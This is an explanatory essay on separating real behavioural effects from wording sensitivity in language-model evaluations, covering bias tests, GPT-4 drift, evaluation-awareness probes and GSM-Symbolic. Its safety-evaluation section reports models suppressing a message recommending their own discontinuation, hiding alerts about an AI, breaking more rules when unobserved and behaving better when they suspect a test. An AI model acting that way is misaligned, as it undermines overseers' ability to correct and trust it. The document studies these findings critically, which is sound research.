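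For Qwen3-32B, β was about −0.5, which was extremely unlikely to be due to chance. Making the person a woman multiplied the odds of "professor" by about 0.61. For a biography with a 50% probability of "professor", this would lower the probability to 38%. But for most biographies the probability was already close to 0% or 100%, with log-odds that typically varied by 15 to 20. At a log-odds of 15, the same shift lowers the probability from 99.99997% to 99.99995%. The swap therefore changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase did, or about 31 biographies. A researcher who counted only changed answers might have concluded that the model was unbiased.

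A small shift of this kind matters when many cases lie close to a cut-off or when a system ranks people by score. Suppose a hiring program assesses 10,000 women and 200 of them (2%) score just above the cut-off. With a consistent shift against women, all 200 could lose their places, and no other woman would gain one. If a harmless rewording instead flips 1,500 decisions (15%), half in each direction, 750 women gain a place and 750 lose one. This instability is a serious fault, but it is not evidence of bias against women.

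The distinction also limits what we can conclude from DiscrimEval, a set of yes-or-no decisions about people with different profiles. Yang and colleagues used 70 of its scenarios and compared a 60-year-old white man with 14 profiles that differed in gender, race or age. For Llama-3.1-70B, changing the race to Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, twice the effect in the biographies. But none of the 14 contrasts was significant against the paraphrase baseline on either model.

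All of these tests measured the size of the change and ignored its direction. They did not demonstrate that changing the profile moved the outputs further than a paraphrase did, but the changes could still have had a consistent direction, and a claim of discrimination depends on that. Testing for it would require comparing the average signed shift for each profile with the average signed shift for the paraphrases.

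A study with a different design found some demographic effects that a harmless edit did not explain. In *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) inserted "White", "Black" or the neutral word "standing" in the same place in multiple-choice questions about people. They measured accuracy with F1, which runs from 0 to 1. Averaged over five models, F1 rose by 0.102 with "Black" and 0.025 with "White", and fell by 0.008 with "standing". Almost all of the change came from three models, for which "Black" raised F1 by 0.12 to 0.20 and "standing" lowered it by no more than 0.04. The two Qwen3 models' scores hardly changed with any of the words.

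A placebo word is useful because it changes the text in the same place and by the same amount as the tested word. But one word is a narrow baseline. "Standing", for example, describes what someone is doing at the moment, so it would read oddly in a scene about two people walking, like one in Zhang, Wu and colleagues' paper. Several neutral adjectives, such as "tall" or "left-handed", would make the comparison stronger.

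### What a null result leaves open

With 100 cases, even a fairly large effect can go unnoticed. Suppose a sex swap and a paraphrase each flip 10 answers, with no overlap. The standard error of the difference is then √(0.2/100), or 4.5 percentage points. With the correction for 12 tests that Yang and colleagues used, the swap would need to flip roughly 12 more answers than the paraphrase to count as significant. In Yang and colleagues' simulations, JSD detected moderate effects that flip rates almost always missed. But JSD requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial providers don't reveal, and it doesn't suit open-ended answers.

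The exam questions give a more precise result but do not rule out an effect. The 95% interval for the smaller model's excess flip rate, calculated from the reported p-value, runs from about −2 to +3 percentage points. A researcher who wants to claim that the effect is negligible should decide beforehand what size would matter, such as 2 points, and show that the whole interval lies within that limit. These data would not meet a 2-point limit, because the interval extends to about +3.

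A poor paraphrase can also hide a real effect. In one case, a patient describes a "somewhat intense ache", and the matched paraphrase says "fairly intense". Only one word differs, but a triage nurse might take the second description more seriously. If some paraphrases change the right answer, the baseline includes answer changes that the model was right to make, so a tested edit can have a real effect and still not exceed the baseline. People should therefore check the paraphrases in the same way as the tested edits.

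Long rewrites are harder to match. The uncertain and colourful versions typically changed more than half of the text. When an edit changed more than a fifth of the text, only 22% of the paraphrases came within half a point of their target. In one extreme case, GPT-5.2 reached a greater length by adding that the pain was "more of an ache than a sharp stab", which the patient had not said. All the paraphrases that missed their targets changed too little text, which should have made the tested edits look stronger by comparison. The mismatch in length is therefore unlikely to explain the null results for uncertain language, but it makes the positive result for colourful language a little weaker than it looks.

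Edits of similar length can still differ in the kinds of words they change. A sex swap mostly changes pronouns, while a paraphrase changes adverbs, verbs and adjectives, which may have more influence on a diagnosis. If the sex swap has little more effect than the paraphrase, the model may hardly react to sex, or it may react to sex about as strongly as to those other words.

### Does the cause matter to the patient?

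A patient whose diagnosis changes with a pronoun has reason to object that it makes no difference whether the model was biased or merely unstable. Each exam question has only one right answer, which the patient's sex should not affect, so whenever the model's answer flips, it got at least one of the two versions wrong. These errors are not excused by the similar flip rate for paraphrases, which means that rewording a sentence is about as risky as changing the patient's sex.

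The raw flip rate is therefore more relevant than the excess over the baseline when deciding whether to use the model. The excess helps in choosing a remedy. If the problem is instability, a hospital could give the model each case in several wordings and take the most common answer. This would not remove a consistent bias against women, because the patient is a woman in every wording.

Instability can also harm one group more than another even when the model doesn't identify the group. Tonneau and colleagues asked their models to guess each user's race. OLMo-2-7B never guessed that a user was Black from a prompt in African American English, yet the dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other two models' answers. In their analysis, the reading level of a prompt helped predict the answer for every model and task. A test that subtracts the effect of wording would remove some of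 this disparity from its results, but people who write in the dialect would still get different advice.

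## Telling a change in behaviour from a reaction to wording in safety evaluations

Safety evaluations often test whether a model behaves differently under some condition, such as when it faces replacement, when nobody is watching, or after its developer updates it. Apart from updates, these conditions usually reach the model only as text, so it may be reacting to the condition or to the words that describe it. If the behaviour changes more than it does under paraphrasing alone, a reaction to wording is a less likely explanation for the one wording tested, but a claim about behaviour covers many wordings and situations.

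Suppose a researcher suspects that an office assistant breaks more rules when nobody reads its logs. Three findings together would make this a genuine shift in behaviour:

- The effect follows the meaning. The assistant breaks more rules whether the prompt says that nobody reads the logs, that logging is off or that the system deletes its records every night, but not when a similar sentence says that somebody reads every log.
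- The change goes in the direction the researcher predicted before the test. A reaction to odd wording could just as easily make the assistant more careful.
- The effect carries over to settings that played no part in finding it, for example from sorting email to approving expenses.

A real change in behaviour can still have an innocent cause. For example, an assistant that stops asking for approval when its manager is away may be making a sensible choice.

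### A lost ability or a new default answer

In 2023 many users suspected that OpenAI's GPT-4 was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions. One test asked the model whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The first reported accuracy was 97.6% for the March version and 2.4% for the June version (Scientific American, *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*). The June figure is odd because guessing on a yes-or-no question should give about 50%.

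Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering yes. They ran the test again on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes greater than 30. The March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. None of the four versions could reliably tell primes from composites. Even when the March GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning, it typically listed the possible divisors and said none of them worked, without doing the division.

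Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own. On the balanced set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. The June version labelled nearly every number composite, which is correct for half the set.

The composites behind GPT-4's 84% score were much easier than the ones Narayanan and Kapoor used. They were sampled at random from those between 1,000 and 20,000, about two thirds of which are even or end in 5. A program that called every number prime unless it was even or ended in 5 would get all the primes and two thirds of the composites right, for a total score of about 84%. In the examples that Chen and colleagues print, the March version correctly rejects 16450 because it is even and 9175 because it is divisible by 5, but fails to identify 3 as a factor of 4323. The 84% is therefore poor evidence that GPT-4 had, and then lost, any ability beyond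 checking last digits, although the match does not prove that it relied on them.

However, the average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4, about the length of "[No]", even though the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. When the prompt did not ask for steps, accuracy fell much less, from 59.6% to 51.0%. A second task was to count the "happy numbers" in a short range, which requires repeatedly squaring digits and adding the squares. On that task, the average reply shrank from 2,164 characters to 10, and accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%.

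The June version therefore also failed to write out its reasoning on a new task, so this change is better supported than a loss of mathematical ability. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, which a model acquires mainly in its long initial training, from behaviour, which later fine-tuning can easily alter. Showing that the model had lost a capability would require trying other prompts and finding that none restored the old performance. Narayanan and Kapoor also questioned a reported decline in programming. The June version had started adding text around its code, and the test counted only output that ran exactly as written, without checking whether the code itself was correct.

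### Recognising a test or recognising its format

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, whether or not it then behaves differently. A researcher can ask a model whether a conversation looks like a test, but the question itself mentions testing. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) avoided this by examining Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's activations, the numbers that represent a text inside the model.

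They built a linear probe by averaging the activations for contexts about testing and subtracting the average for contexts about deployment (ordinary use). The result is a direction, and a new prompt's score is how far its activations point in that direction, averaged over its tokens. They measured the probe's performance by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt scores as more test-like than a randomly chosen deployment prompt. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

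The probe scored 0.816. As controls, Nguyen and colleagues tried to sort the same prompts by length alone, which scored 0.584, and by the number of special characters, which scored 0.598. Random directions scored 0.517. They concluded that the probe had learned something meaningful and was not just exploiting spurious correlations.

The controls rule out two simple explanations, length and punctuation, but a prompt's format involves more than these. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the prompts their probe classed as tests often had more structure, and that real users' mathematics questions could look like tests when they resembled benchmark problems. They also chose the best of the model's 80 layers using the same dataset that produced the 0.816, which inflates the figure somewhat, though the probe also worked on several other datasets.

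In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated a prompt's format from its purpose by pairing each format, test or casual, with each purpose, testing or ordinary use. Benchmark questions served as tests in test format, and real users' chat messages served as ordinary use in casual format. A language model rewrote user messages as benchmark questions to create ordinary use in test format, and opening lines from a dialogue benchmark served as tests in casual format. Devbunova trained a standard probe on only the first two kinds of prompt, matched for length, and a "paired" probe on all four. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classed as tests, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

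| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in benchmark format | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Tests in casual format | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| User messages in casual format | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| User messages in benchmark format | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The standard probe's classifications matched the benchmark format almost perfectly. When user messages were rewritten in an academic tone without the benchmark layout, the probe classed almost none of them as tests, so it was not responding to formality in general.

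The paired probe may have succeeded by learning where the prompts came from. It was evaluated on a held-out fifth of the same data, in which every casual test came from the dialogue benchmark, so it could have done well by recognising that benchmark's style. When Devbunova tried it on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets used for safety testing, it classed none of them as tests. This may be because those prompts read like requests from ill-meaning users. Either way, the probe's success on the paired data is not evidence that it can recognise tests in general.

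The correct answer for the casual tests is also open to question, because the opening line of an everyday dialogue may contain nothing to show that a researcher took it from a benchmark. A probe that classifies the line as ordinary conversation is wrong according to the label, but a careful human reader might classify it the same way.

Models' own answers also depend on format. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked 37 open models to classify chat transcripts as tests or ordinary use. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. On Devbunova's four kinds of prompt, the best score was 0.622, and Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, which is about chance. Some of that drop may come from the doubtful labels.

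Which model wrote a transcript can also affect whether it looks like a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected transcripts of ordinary use from six models and had each model judge all of them. Although none of the transcripts came from a test, which model wrote them explained 11.25% of the variation in the judges' scores. Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts looked most like ordinary use to every judge. A judge could therefore seem better at spotting tests in a study that took its ordinary transcripts from Claude than in one that took them from GPT models, and such choices can change how the judges rank.

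Having the judge rewrite the end of each conversation did not remove the effect, even when it replaced nine messages. Li and colleagues recommend using transcripts from the judge's own model family. Where there are none, they rescale each family's scores to match the average and spread of scores for the judge's own family, then move the original scores a tenth of the way towards the rescaled ones. This brought the results closer to those from own-family transcripts.

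In the full benchmark, 12 models distinguished tests from ordinary use with AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.89. But the tests were mostly short questions and answers, while the ordinary transcripts included a larger share of long coding sessions, so format may still account for some of this performance.

A test result can still be informative when the model recognises the test. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by an artificial environment. If real users also bring tasks that look like tests, the model will be suspicious in deployment too, so its test behaviour is still representative. A clue that exists only in the test environment, such as an implausible file system, is a bigger problem.

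### Whether awareness changes what a model does

Some reasoning models write that they may be in a test, so researchers can add or delete such remarks and let the model continue. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Schoen and colleagues found that editing these remarks changed how often models took covert actions, while Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on open-weight reasoning models' answers. These findings may be compatible because they concern different outcomes.

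The same paper cites a study by Aranguri and Bloom in which models that stated their awareness of being tested often behaved more safely. The prompt could explain this correlation, since a crudely harmful request may both look like a test and be easy to refuse.

A model's behaviour may also depend on what kind of test it infers. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B sometimes reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, and sometimes that the user was testing its boundaries. It complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it inferred a test of instruction-following. A study that counts both kinds of reasoning as "awareness" could find little overall effect even if each kind had a large one.

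Other researchers alter the model's internal state. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which suppressing components linked to "fake or suspicious content" made the model mention testing less and misbehave more. This fits the explanation that the model behaved better because it suspected a test. But the same components may also make the model wary of real fraud, and suppressing them would then encourage misbehaviour for that reason instead. As with the patching of the X-ray model, changing a component can show that it has an effect but not what it represents.

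Stated awareness is also a poor guide to what the model detects internally. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared the two in six open models. Probes could separate tests from ordinary use in all six, but at least 93.9% of each model's responses to an honesty test contained no sign of awareness. The correlation between a prompt's probe score and what the model wrote never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value. Given the problems with probes, the internal signal may partly reflect format, but a model's failure to mention testing is still weak evidence that it hasn't detected a test.

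The simplest experiment is to tell the model what kind of situation it is in. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests, either unchanged or with one of four framings. Average compliance was 18.0% for the unchanged requests, 13.2% when the prompt said a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it said the situation was real.

If the models were behaving well because they believed they were in a test, these two framings should have had opposite effects. Instead, both made models more cautious, which suggests that the models were responding to being told that the answer matters. The other two framings left average compliance almost unchanged, at 18.1%, so the models were not responding to just any added framing. Of the 140 combinations of model and framing, 21 showed a significant effect when a judge model scored the responses, but only 1 did when a program scored them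 by looking for keywords.

In a separate experiment, Nayan and colleagues gave one small reasoning model 2,587 requests, each in a "real" and a "hypothetical" version. The hypothetical version lowered outright refusals from 16.5% to 10.7%, but compliance hardly changed, going from 11.2% to 11.4%. Most of the drop in refusals came from a shift to ambiguous answers.

Making a test more realistic sometimes reduces misbehaviour. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites a study of Google's Gemini agents in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave brought measured sabotage close to zero. This result goes against the worry that models behave well only when they spot a test, but having fewer nudges could have produced it without any change in the models' awareness of being tested.

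### Bias tests that reveal their purpose

Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, studied how the results of gender bias tests change when the prompt reveals what is being tested. They measured which pronouns six open models associated with physical attributes such as baldness or long hair. They varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it contained an instruction. In a word-association task, for example, the plainest version began with "The word that immediately comes to mind when I hear", followed by the attribute. The version that mentioned gender replaced "word" with "gendered pronoun".

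For each attribute, they compared the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they" under two prompts:

shift = ½ × ( |change in "he"| + |change in "she"| + |change in "they"| )

If the probabilities go from 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the shift is ½ × (0.3 + 0 + 0.3) = 0.3, so 30% of the probability has moved. For most models the average shift was about 0.5. Mentioning gender usually had a larger effect than adding an instruction.

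All six models moved away from "he" and towards "they", as Gao and Kreiss had predicted from the idea that models learn to behave more fairly in settings that look like tests. The researchers then made gender more prominent in the prompts of two published benchmarks. The bias scores changed significantly on both, and in some cases the bias reversed.

A shift in the same direction across models and task formats is hard to attribute to random sensitivity to wording. But it doesn't show that the models detected a bias test, and Gao and Kreiss explicitly decline to claim that they did. Texts that discuss gender may use "they" more often, and a model trained on them would reproduce that pattern. Some edits also changed the task, since asking for a gendered pronoun is different from asking for any word that comes to mind.

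A further experiment could separate these explanations with two new kinds of prompt. One would mention gender in an ordinary setting, such as a tailor's note about a customer. The other would look like a bias benchmark without mentioning gender. If models used "they" more often only in the first kind, the topic would be the more likely cause. Whatever the cause, a benchmark that is explicitly about gender measures how models write when gender is the subject, which may not predict well how they describe a bald stranger in a story.

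### Varying many conditions at once

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, is the most systematic attempt to find out what drives misbehaviour. It studies "unsanctioned behaviour", meaning actions a model takes on its own that violate norms or people's intentions. A propensity is how readily a model does something of its own accord, rather than whether it can.

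The researchers built 11 environments, some of them variants of the same scenario. In one, an assistant that picks out important messages for a chief executive can suppress a message recommending that the company discontinue the assistant. In another, a spam filter can hide a security alert about an AI system.

A model that suppresses the message may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the researchers may have found a prompt that can make it do almost anything. We would expect different results under these two explanations if the threat were removed and the rest of the scenario stayed the same. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore varied 12 factors independently and focused on how the rate of misbehaviour changed. They called six of the factors strategic because they affect whether misbehaviour would help an agent achieve a goal.

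| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| The prompt gives the AI a goal | Instructions not to misbehave |
| The AI's goal conflicts with people's | Instructions to act independently or consult people |
| The AI faces replacement or restriction | Instructions on how to reason |
| People will review its actions | Amount of irrelevant content |
| Misbehaving would achieve its aim | Date of the scenario |
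| Its reasoning is private | Name of the tag around its reasoning |

With 23 models, this produced 628,653 samples. Järviniemi and colleagues fitted a logistic model to them:

P(unsanctioned action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁(F₁) − … − c₁₂(F₁₂)))

F₁ to F₁₂ are the settings of the 12 factors, b sets the starting rate for a given model and environment, and each c is the effect of one factor's setting. The formula is easier to read in terms of odds:

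odds = P / (1 − P) = exp(b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂))

Adding 0.69 to the sum doubles the odds, because exp(0.69) is about 2. This odds ratio of 2 raises a rate of 1% to about 2%, 5% to about 10%, and 33% to 50%. Odds ratios make it easier than percentage points do to compare a factor's effect on a model that rarely misbehaves with its effect on one that often does. For example, a rise from 1% to 5% and one from 50% to 54% are both four points, but the first multiplies the odds by about 5.2 and the second by only 1.17.

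The formula assumes that each factor multiplies the odds by the same amount whatever the other factors are. This limits its use for studying strategy, because an agent trying to save itself should respond to a threat mainly when its action could avert the threat, and the formula has no term for that combination.

To compare the two groups of factors, the researchers measured how much each improved the fit. If A is the improvement in log-likelihood from the strategic factors alone, B the improvement from the non-strategic ones alone and C the improvement from all 12, then

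strategic share = (A − B + C) / 2C

For example, if A is 60, B is 50 and C is 100, the share is 55%. The actual share was slightly over half, and most models fell between 30% and 70%. This comparison excludes six models because their data were inconclusive. The share was not clearly higher or lower in more capable models.

An even split is hard to interpret, as Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge, because it depends on which factors they chose and how forcefully they wrote each one into the prompt. Goal conflicts and threats often took up several paragraphs, while the cues about whether misbehaviour would work were subtler. The small effects of those cues are some evidence that the models were not calculating consequences, but the models may instead have missed the cues.

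The results for individual factors come closer to meeting the criteria for a genuine shift. Goal instructions and goal conflicts increased unsanctioned behaviour, as the researchers had predicted, in 92% of the cases where they had a clear effect on a model in an environment. The factors were worded differently in each environment, so a quirk of one wording cannot easily explain this. Threats and private reasoning had less consistent effects. More irrelevant content increased misbehaviour in Anthropic's models but reduced it in Meta's.

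Even when an effect is large and consistent, it is necessary to check what the model did. Goal conflict had its largest effects on the Claude 4.5 models, especially in an environment where a user asks for an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. These models practically always sent the email when there was no conflict, but when there was one they often asked the user for clarification first, which counted as unsanctioned because time was short. That is a real change in behaviour, but it may reflect ordinary caution in a tense situation. The Claude 4.5 models also often wrote that they might be in a test, so they might behave differently outside one.

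### Tuning a scenario and then removing one factor

Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in the first versions of their environments, so they modified the scenarios until some appeared. Other researchers do the same, and it is a reasonable way to show that a safeguard can fail. But it can produce a false explanation of the failure, through what Järviniemi and colleagues call circular analysis.

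Suppose a researcher writes a scenario in which a company threatens to replace a model, and the model behaves well. The researcher keeps rewriting the scenario until the model misbehaves, then deletes the threat. The model misbehaves less, and the researcher concludes that it was trying to preserve itself.

The drop could occur even if the threat had no effect. For example, one wording in 20 might produce misbehaviour 20% of the time and the rest never, with or without a threat. The researcher tries wordings that contain a threat until one gives 20%. Deleting the threat creates a new wording, which has a 1 in 20 chance of also having a 20% rate, so its expected rate is 1%. The threat then seems to explain nearly all the misbehaviour. In practice the two wordings share most of their text, so the drop would be smaller, but it would still suggest self-preservation.

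This is regression to the mean. The researcher chose one version for its extreme result and compared it with a version that wasn't chosen that way. Running both versions thousands more times would not help, because 20% is the true rate for the chosen wording.

Järviniemi and colleagues reduced the problem by tuning their scenarios to raise the average rate of misbehaviour across combinations of the 12 factors. They tried each modification on random combinations and randomly chosen models. A scenario tuned this way has no built-in tendency to work better with a threat than without one. A researcher who already has a tuned scenario could instead write many new versions of it, half with the threat and half without, and compare the averages.

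Fairer tuning reduces bias in the comparison between factors, but researchers still adjusted the scenarios to produce misbehaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues say it is unclear how well their results apply to more natural settings.

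## Reading published robustness results

Readers often encounter a published robustness result as a single sentence, such as "accuracy fell by ten points when the wording changed". To judge the result, they need to know what the researchers edited, whether the edit should have changed the correct answer, how the researchers scored the outputs, what they compared the fall with, and which conclusions the design supports. Three studies that drew broad conclusions from edited benchmarks show how much these details matter.

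### GSM-Symbolic

GSM8K is a public set of grade-school mathematics problems, so its questions may have been in models' training data. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates. One template gives the total number of toys and the numbers of building blocks, stuffed animals and stacking rings, and the task is to find the number of bouncy balls. A program filled each template with new names and numbers 50 times, recalculating the answer each time, to produce 5,000 questions.

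Other versions changed the problem itself. Some added one or two clauses that the solver has to use, such as a discount on phone bills above $10. The NoOp set (short for "no operation") added a clause meant to be irrelevant. In one NoOp problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The expected answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

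The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the 25 models.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra steps | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
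| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Scores stayed much closer to those on the original questions when only the names changed than when the numbers changed. Mirzadeh and colleagues also stressed how much each model's accuracy varied among the 50 sets of new questions. They hypothesised that current language models cannot perform genuine logical reasoning and instead try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data.

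### Did new names and numbers lower accuracy?

The original paper tested each model's 50 new scores against its score on the 100 original questions and found significant differences for most models. That test treats the original score as exact. But Phi-3.5-mini's original score of 88 out of 100 has a 95% interval of roughly 80 to 93, so its fall to 82.1 could be due to which 100 questions the researchers happened to choose.

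Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, repeated the comparison with a statistical test that allows for uncertainty in both scores. Three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new questions, one did significantly better, and the other 21 showed no significant difference. They found weak evidence of a general drop when they analysed seven models from different families together.

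Even these few differences may be unreliable. Two of the four models are Gemma-7b, which fell from 50.0 to 25.6, and Llama3-8b, which rose from 61.0 to 74.6. Each has exactly the same published average and standard deviation on the new questions as its instruction-tuned version. Two such matches would be a strange coincidence, so an error in copying the results seems more likely.

Ivanova and colleagues also argued that the variation among the 50 sets was unsurprising. If a model has the same chance p of solving each of 100 questions, its score has a standard deviation of 100 × √(p(1 − p)/100) points. For Gemma2-9b-it, p is 0.791, which gives a standard deviation of 4.1 points. The observed standard deviation was 3.0 points, less than the formula predicts. The formula also explains why variation grew as the problems became harder, since p(1 − p) rises as accuracy falls from near 100% towards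 50%.

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that this was the wrong standard. They argued that someone who truly understands a problem should solve it whatever names it uses, so success shouldn't depend on chance. They showed that Gemma2-9b did not always solve a question with new names after solving the original. This argument is reasonable, but it concerns consistency on individual questions and doesn't require average accuracy to fall. It also assumes that people who understand such problems almost never make mistakes, which Mirzadeh and colleagues say they believe but did not test on people.

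The published totals gave Ivanova and colleagues no way to match each original question with its own variants. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, did this by running 20 of the open models again. They fitted an equation to each model's answers:

ln[p/(1 − p)] = aₜ + b × V

Here p is the chance of a correct answer and aₜ is how easy template t is for that model. V is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version, so a negative b means the new versions are harder. To measure the uncertainty in b, they resampled whole templates 2,000 times, because the 50 versions of one problem are not independent.

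Eight of the 20 models showed a significant effect, which does challenge the claim of a general decline, as the researchers say. But 20 tests at the 5% level would produce about one false positive on average, so eight are hard to dismiss as chance. The non-significant results for the other 12 models also don't prove that their accuracy stayed the same.

### Harder sums

Some of the fall may come from harder arithmetic. Mirzadeh and colleagues said they chose number ranges close to the originals, but Ivanova and colleagues noticed that the template about toys couldn't generate the original problem. That problem has 62 toys, including 14 bouncy balls, while the template allows only 100 to 500 toys and 85 to 200 bouncy balls.

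To estimate the effect, Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models added numbers of various lengths correctly. They then predicted how often each model would get all three calculations in the toy problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the prediction was 86.6% with numbers like those in the original and 82.1% with the template's numbers. The 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall fall of 5.9 points. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points. One template can't establish that arithmetic explains the overall fall, but it shows that new numbers may be a harder test even for a model that chooses every operation correctly.

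Długosz and colleagues found the same shift across the whole dataset. They calculated each question's number load, γ, by adding the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in its text. The original toy problem contains 62, 31, 8 and 9, for a γ of 5.1. An invented variant with 280, 60, 50 and 50 has a γ of 7.6. When they added γ to their equation, the effect of the new versions was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

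Losing significance is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the new versions tend to have larger numbers. The equation therefore has trouble separating the effect of number size from the effect of the new version, and both estimates become less certain. Mirzadeh and colleagues also partly address whether arithmetic errors explain the fall in accuracy. They checked the calculations in Gemma2-9b-it's solutions and found that 98.9% were right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new questions. If a typical problem takes four calculations, that difference would lower accuracy by about 2.3 points, compared with an actual fall of 7.9.

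Długosz and colleagues looked for other causes by rewriting the worked examples that come before each question. Phi-2's drop persisted when the model answered in prose but disappeared when it wrote code for a computer to run, which suggests that arithmetic was the problem. Gemma-2b's drop disappeared when the examples listed the known quantities first, so the model may have had trouble keeping track of them. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B did significantly worse on new questions only with the standard GSM8K examples, and large numbers had little effect on them. Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation for these two models' drops except patterns learned in training, though they acknowledge that extreme sensitivity to format could produce the same results. A general claim about how language models handle new numbers would hide these differences.

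### Were the added clauses irrelevant?

The NoOp drops are too large for these objections to explain. Ivanova and colleagues applied their test to these drops and found that all 25 models did significantly worse. It is less clear that every added clause left the correct answer unchanged.

Some of the examples that Mirzadeh and colleagues print are clearer robustness failures than others. One gives current prices, mentions that prices were 10% lower last year, and asks how much Liam should pay "now". O1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90 instead of $291, which is hard to defend because the question asks about current prices. In another example, a customer buys ten loaves and ten muffins, and the question asks how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate" some of each. The expected answer ignores the donation, but a reader could reasonably wonder why the question makes it a condition.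 The example with the small kiwis is somewhere in between, because small kiwis are still kiwis, but school problems rarely include a number for no reason.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tried to measure how much this matters for GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released the NoOp questions, so Opus 4.6 wrote new clauses for 945 problems. Across all of these problems, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged which clauses were truly irrelevant and kept 117. On the problems with those clauses, accuracy fell by no more than two points, and no model's drop was statistically distinguishable from zero.

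GPT-4o lost about 32 points in the original study but almost nothing on the 117 approved clauses, so the smaller losses were not simply a result of newer models being better. The clauses made the difference, but the rejected ones may have been ambiguous, as the post argues, or they may just have been more distracting.

Some rejected clauses changed the problem. One said that a review had found three of a player's three-point baskets to be worth two points, which should lower his total. But another rejected clause said that an item had been on sale for €12 "last month", which is much like the clause about last year's prices in Liam's problem. If GPT-5.5 rejected clauses because they might mislead a model, it removed the cases that the test was meant to include. A second judge, Opus, kept 36% of the clauses, compared with GPT-5.5's 12%, and the two agreed only weakly (kappa of 0.32). The drop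 was negligible with either judge's selection, so the result depends less on GPT-5.5's strictness, but both models could still be making the same mistakes.

With 117 questions, the rerun can rule out a 30-point drop but not a small one. If a clause turned 4% of answers from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, accuracy would drop by 2 points, with a margin of error of about 4.4 points.

Testing people on the same questions could settle much of this dispute. If nine out of ten careful readers answered 190 kiwis, a model that answered 185 would be making a mistake that most people avoid. Neither Mirzadeh and colleagues' paper nor the paper on the rerun includes such a test. For now, the evidence supports a small effect of new names and numbers in some older open models, partly because the new numbers are larger. It also supports a large effect of the added clauses, though the cause is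 still disputed. It doesn't support using the 2024 scores to describe current models. In Golsefid's tests, for example, irrelevant context did less harm to the newer o4-mini than to GPT-4o-mini.

### Memorised methods or harder problems?

A model that has memorised a problem may have stored its answer, or it may have learned to apply a particular method to any problem that looks similar. Changing the numbers in the problem can reveal a stored answer but not a memorised method, because the method still works. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) therefore edits each of 279 competition problems in two ways. A simple edit changes the answer but leaves the solution method intact, while a hard edit changes about as little of the text but makes the original method fail.

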